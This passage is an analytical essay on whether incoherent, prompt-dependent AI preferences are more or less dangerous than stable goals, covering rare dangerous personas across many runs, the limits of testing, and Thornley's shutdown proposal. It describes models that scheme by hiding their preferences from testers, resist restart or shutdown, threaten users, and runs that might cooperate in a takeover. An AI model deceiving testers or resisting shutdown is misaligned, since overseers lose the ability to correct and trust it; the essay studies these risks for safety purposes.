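A goal can also outlast the run in which it began, because an agent can pass it on in notes for later runs or messages to other agents. A model whose preferences depend heavily on its prompt may be especially likely to adopt a goal it reads in its context. Prompt-dependence can even make preferences uniform across conversations, because 10,000 conversations that start with the same instructions are all subject to the same influence. A malicious user who knows which instructions produce a dangerous persona can bring it out deliberately.

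### One dangerous run in 10,000

Suppose that a dangerous persona appears at random in one run out of 10,000, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

In 50,000 runs, the chance is more than 99%, so even a very rare persona can be almost certain to appear at least once. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that companies will run powerful AI systems autonomously and on a massive scale, with wide freedom to act, because this will be so productive. If so, both the number of runs and the harm that a single run can do will grow.

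The comparison with a stable model is less one-sided than it seems from the 63% figure. Suppose training has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a model with stable preferences a dangerous goal, which the model would then have in every run. The table compares 10,000 runs of each model.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one dangerous run | 0.01% | 63% |
| Average number of dangerous runs | 1 | 1 |
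| Number of dangerous runs, if there are any | 10,000 | Usually one or two |

If a single run can cause a catastrophe, the unstable model is far more dangerous. If a catastrophe takes thousands of runs working together, the stable model is more dangerous, because its runs would all share a goal. With the unstable model, other runs might notice the dangerous one and report it. So incoherence can offer some protection against a takeover that requires many runs to cooperate, provided the dangerous runs can't recruit the others.

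The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a particular kind of prompt triggers the persona, the chance of at least one dangerous run may be lower than 63%, but when one occurs, others are likely to occur with it.

### What testing can rule out

Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherence is less likely than a hidden goal to surprise people, because it will be obvious at every stage of development. General unreliability probably will be obvious, but if testers run the unstable model 1,000 times, they have a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous persona. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would have to recognise it when it appeared.

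More test runs won't reveal a persona that appears only under prompts the testers haven't thought of. Since models' choices can change when the same question appears in a realistic deployment, a good test result is only limited evidence of what a model will do elsewhere. This gives developers a reason to want stable preferences, even if stability makes a model more of an agent. If a model has the same preferences under every prompt, a modest number of tests can reveal them.

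Stable preferences make testing more informative about an honest model, but not about a schemer, a model that tries to deceive its testers. A schemer may have perfectly stable preferences and hide them whenever it suspects a test, and testers don't know in advance which kind of model they have.

### Harm without a lasting goal

Some serious harms don't require a lasting goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They think their results make it more important to prevent developers from training models towards badly chosen goals, because a model could still pursue such a goal coherently. Their experiments used tasks with clear right answers, so they couldn't show how often models do this.

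*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a more speculative post, argues that incoherence is itself the most pressing safety problem. It distinguishes three ways in which a model might do something harmful:

- The model reads a safety warning early in a long task but no longer takes it into account when it acts.
- The model never looks for information that would have revealed the danger.
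- The model takes all the relevant information into account and still makes a harmful choice, because its values are wrong.

Testers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by prompting the model to ask for more information. If the model still makes the harmful choice after both changes, wrong values are the likely explanation. The post predicts that forgotten warnings explain most of the inconsistency on long tasks, but it reports no experiments. The tests would still be useful, because a single variance score can't distinguish wrong values from a forgotten warning.

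If companies put unreliable agents in charge of payments, hospital records and electricity, many small errors could together do a lot of damage, even though no system intended it. But people can usually notice such failures and respond to them, whereas a system pursuing a goal against them would try to stop them from responding. This is the strongest reason to consider accidents less dangerous than a coherent adversary, at least while humans can still switch the systems off.

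### Exploiting a rogue system

Goldstein suggests that people could exploit incoherent preferences. If language models ran much of the economy and began to act against human interests, people could take away their resources by offering them a series of losing trades. He thinks this would work even if the models knew they could be exploited, as long as their choices still followed their token probabilities.

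The plan works only if real models are as exploitable as Goldstein's proof implies, and even then a model can avoid exploitation within one conversation. He therefore suggests that short conversations may be safer. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones led it to threaten users. But a rogue system that controlled its resources would probably control its records too, and could keep a list of its past trades.

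Incoherent preferences also leave useful systems open to exploitation. If the authorities can drain a rogue system's funds by rewording their offers, a thief can do the same to a well-behaved system that manages a hospital's budget. Developers will want to remove this weakness from systems that handle money, and they can't easily keep it only in the systems that later turn against them.

Preferences that change between conversations could also make a system harder to switch off. Goldstein points out that if a model has the same preferences in every conversation, it has little reason to resist the end of one, since its successor will pursue the same goals. But if the agent in a single conversation has developed goals that its successor wouldn't share, it may treat a restart as a threat to those goals.

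### Incompleteness by design

Elliott Thornley, who argued that a chooser can avoid losses without complete preferences, has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown. A system would have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

Suppose a model writes sonnets until someone shuts it down. It prefers writing three by noon to writing two by noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon after two sonnets and a shutdown at six after ten. This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent model would prefer the later shutdown if it came after eleven sonnets, and would then have a reason to avoid the earlier one.

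Now suppose the model could spend an hour trying to disable the off switch. Whenever the shutdown came, it would have written fewer sonnets by then than if it had left the switch alone. Interfering would therefore be worse by its own preferences, and it has no preference for a later shutdown that could make up for the loss. It should leave the switch alone and still work hard on its sonnets.

No utility function can represent these preferences, so they are incoherent in the strict sense. But they are very different from preferences that change with the prompt. The gap protects people only if it holds under every wording and persona. If a user could remove it by asking the model to play a character who fears death, the model might resist shutdown in that conversation. A developer using Thornley's proposal would therefore have to make these preferences far more stable than most that researchers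 have measured.
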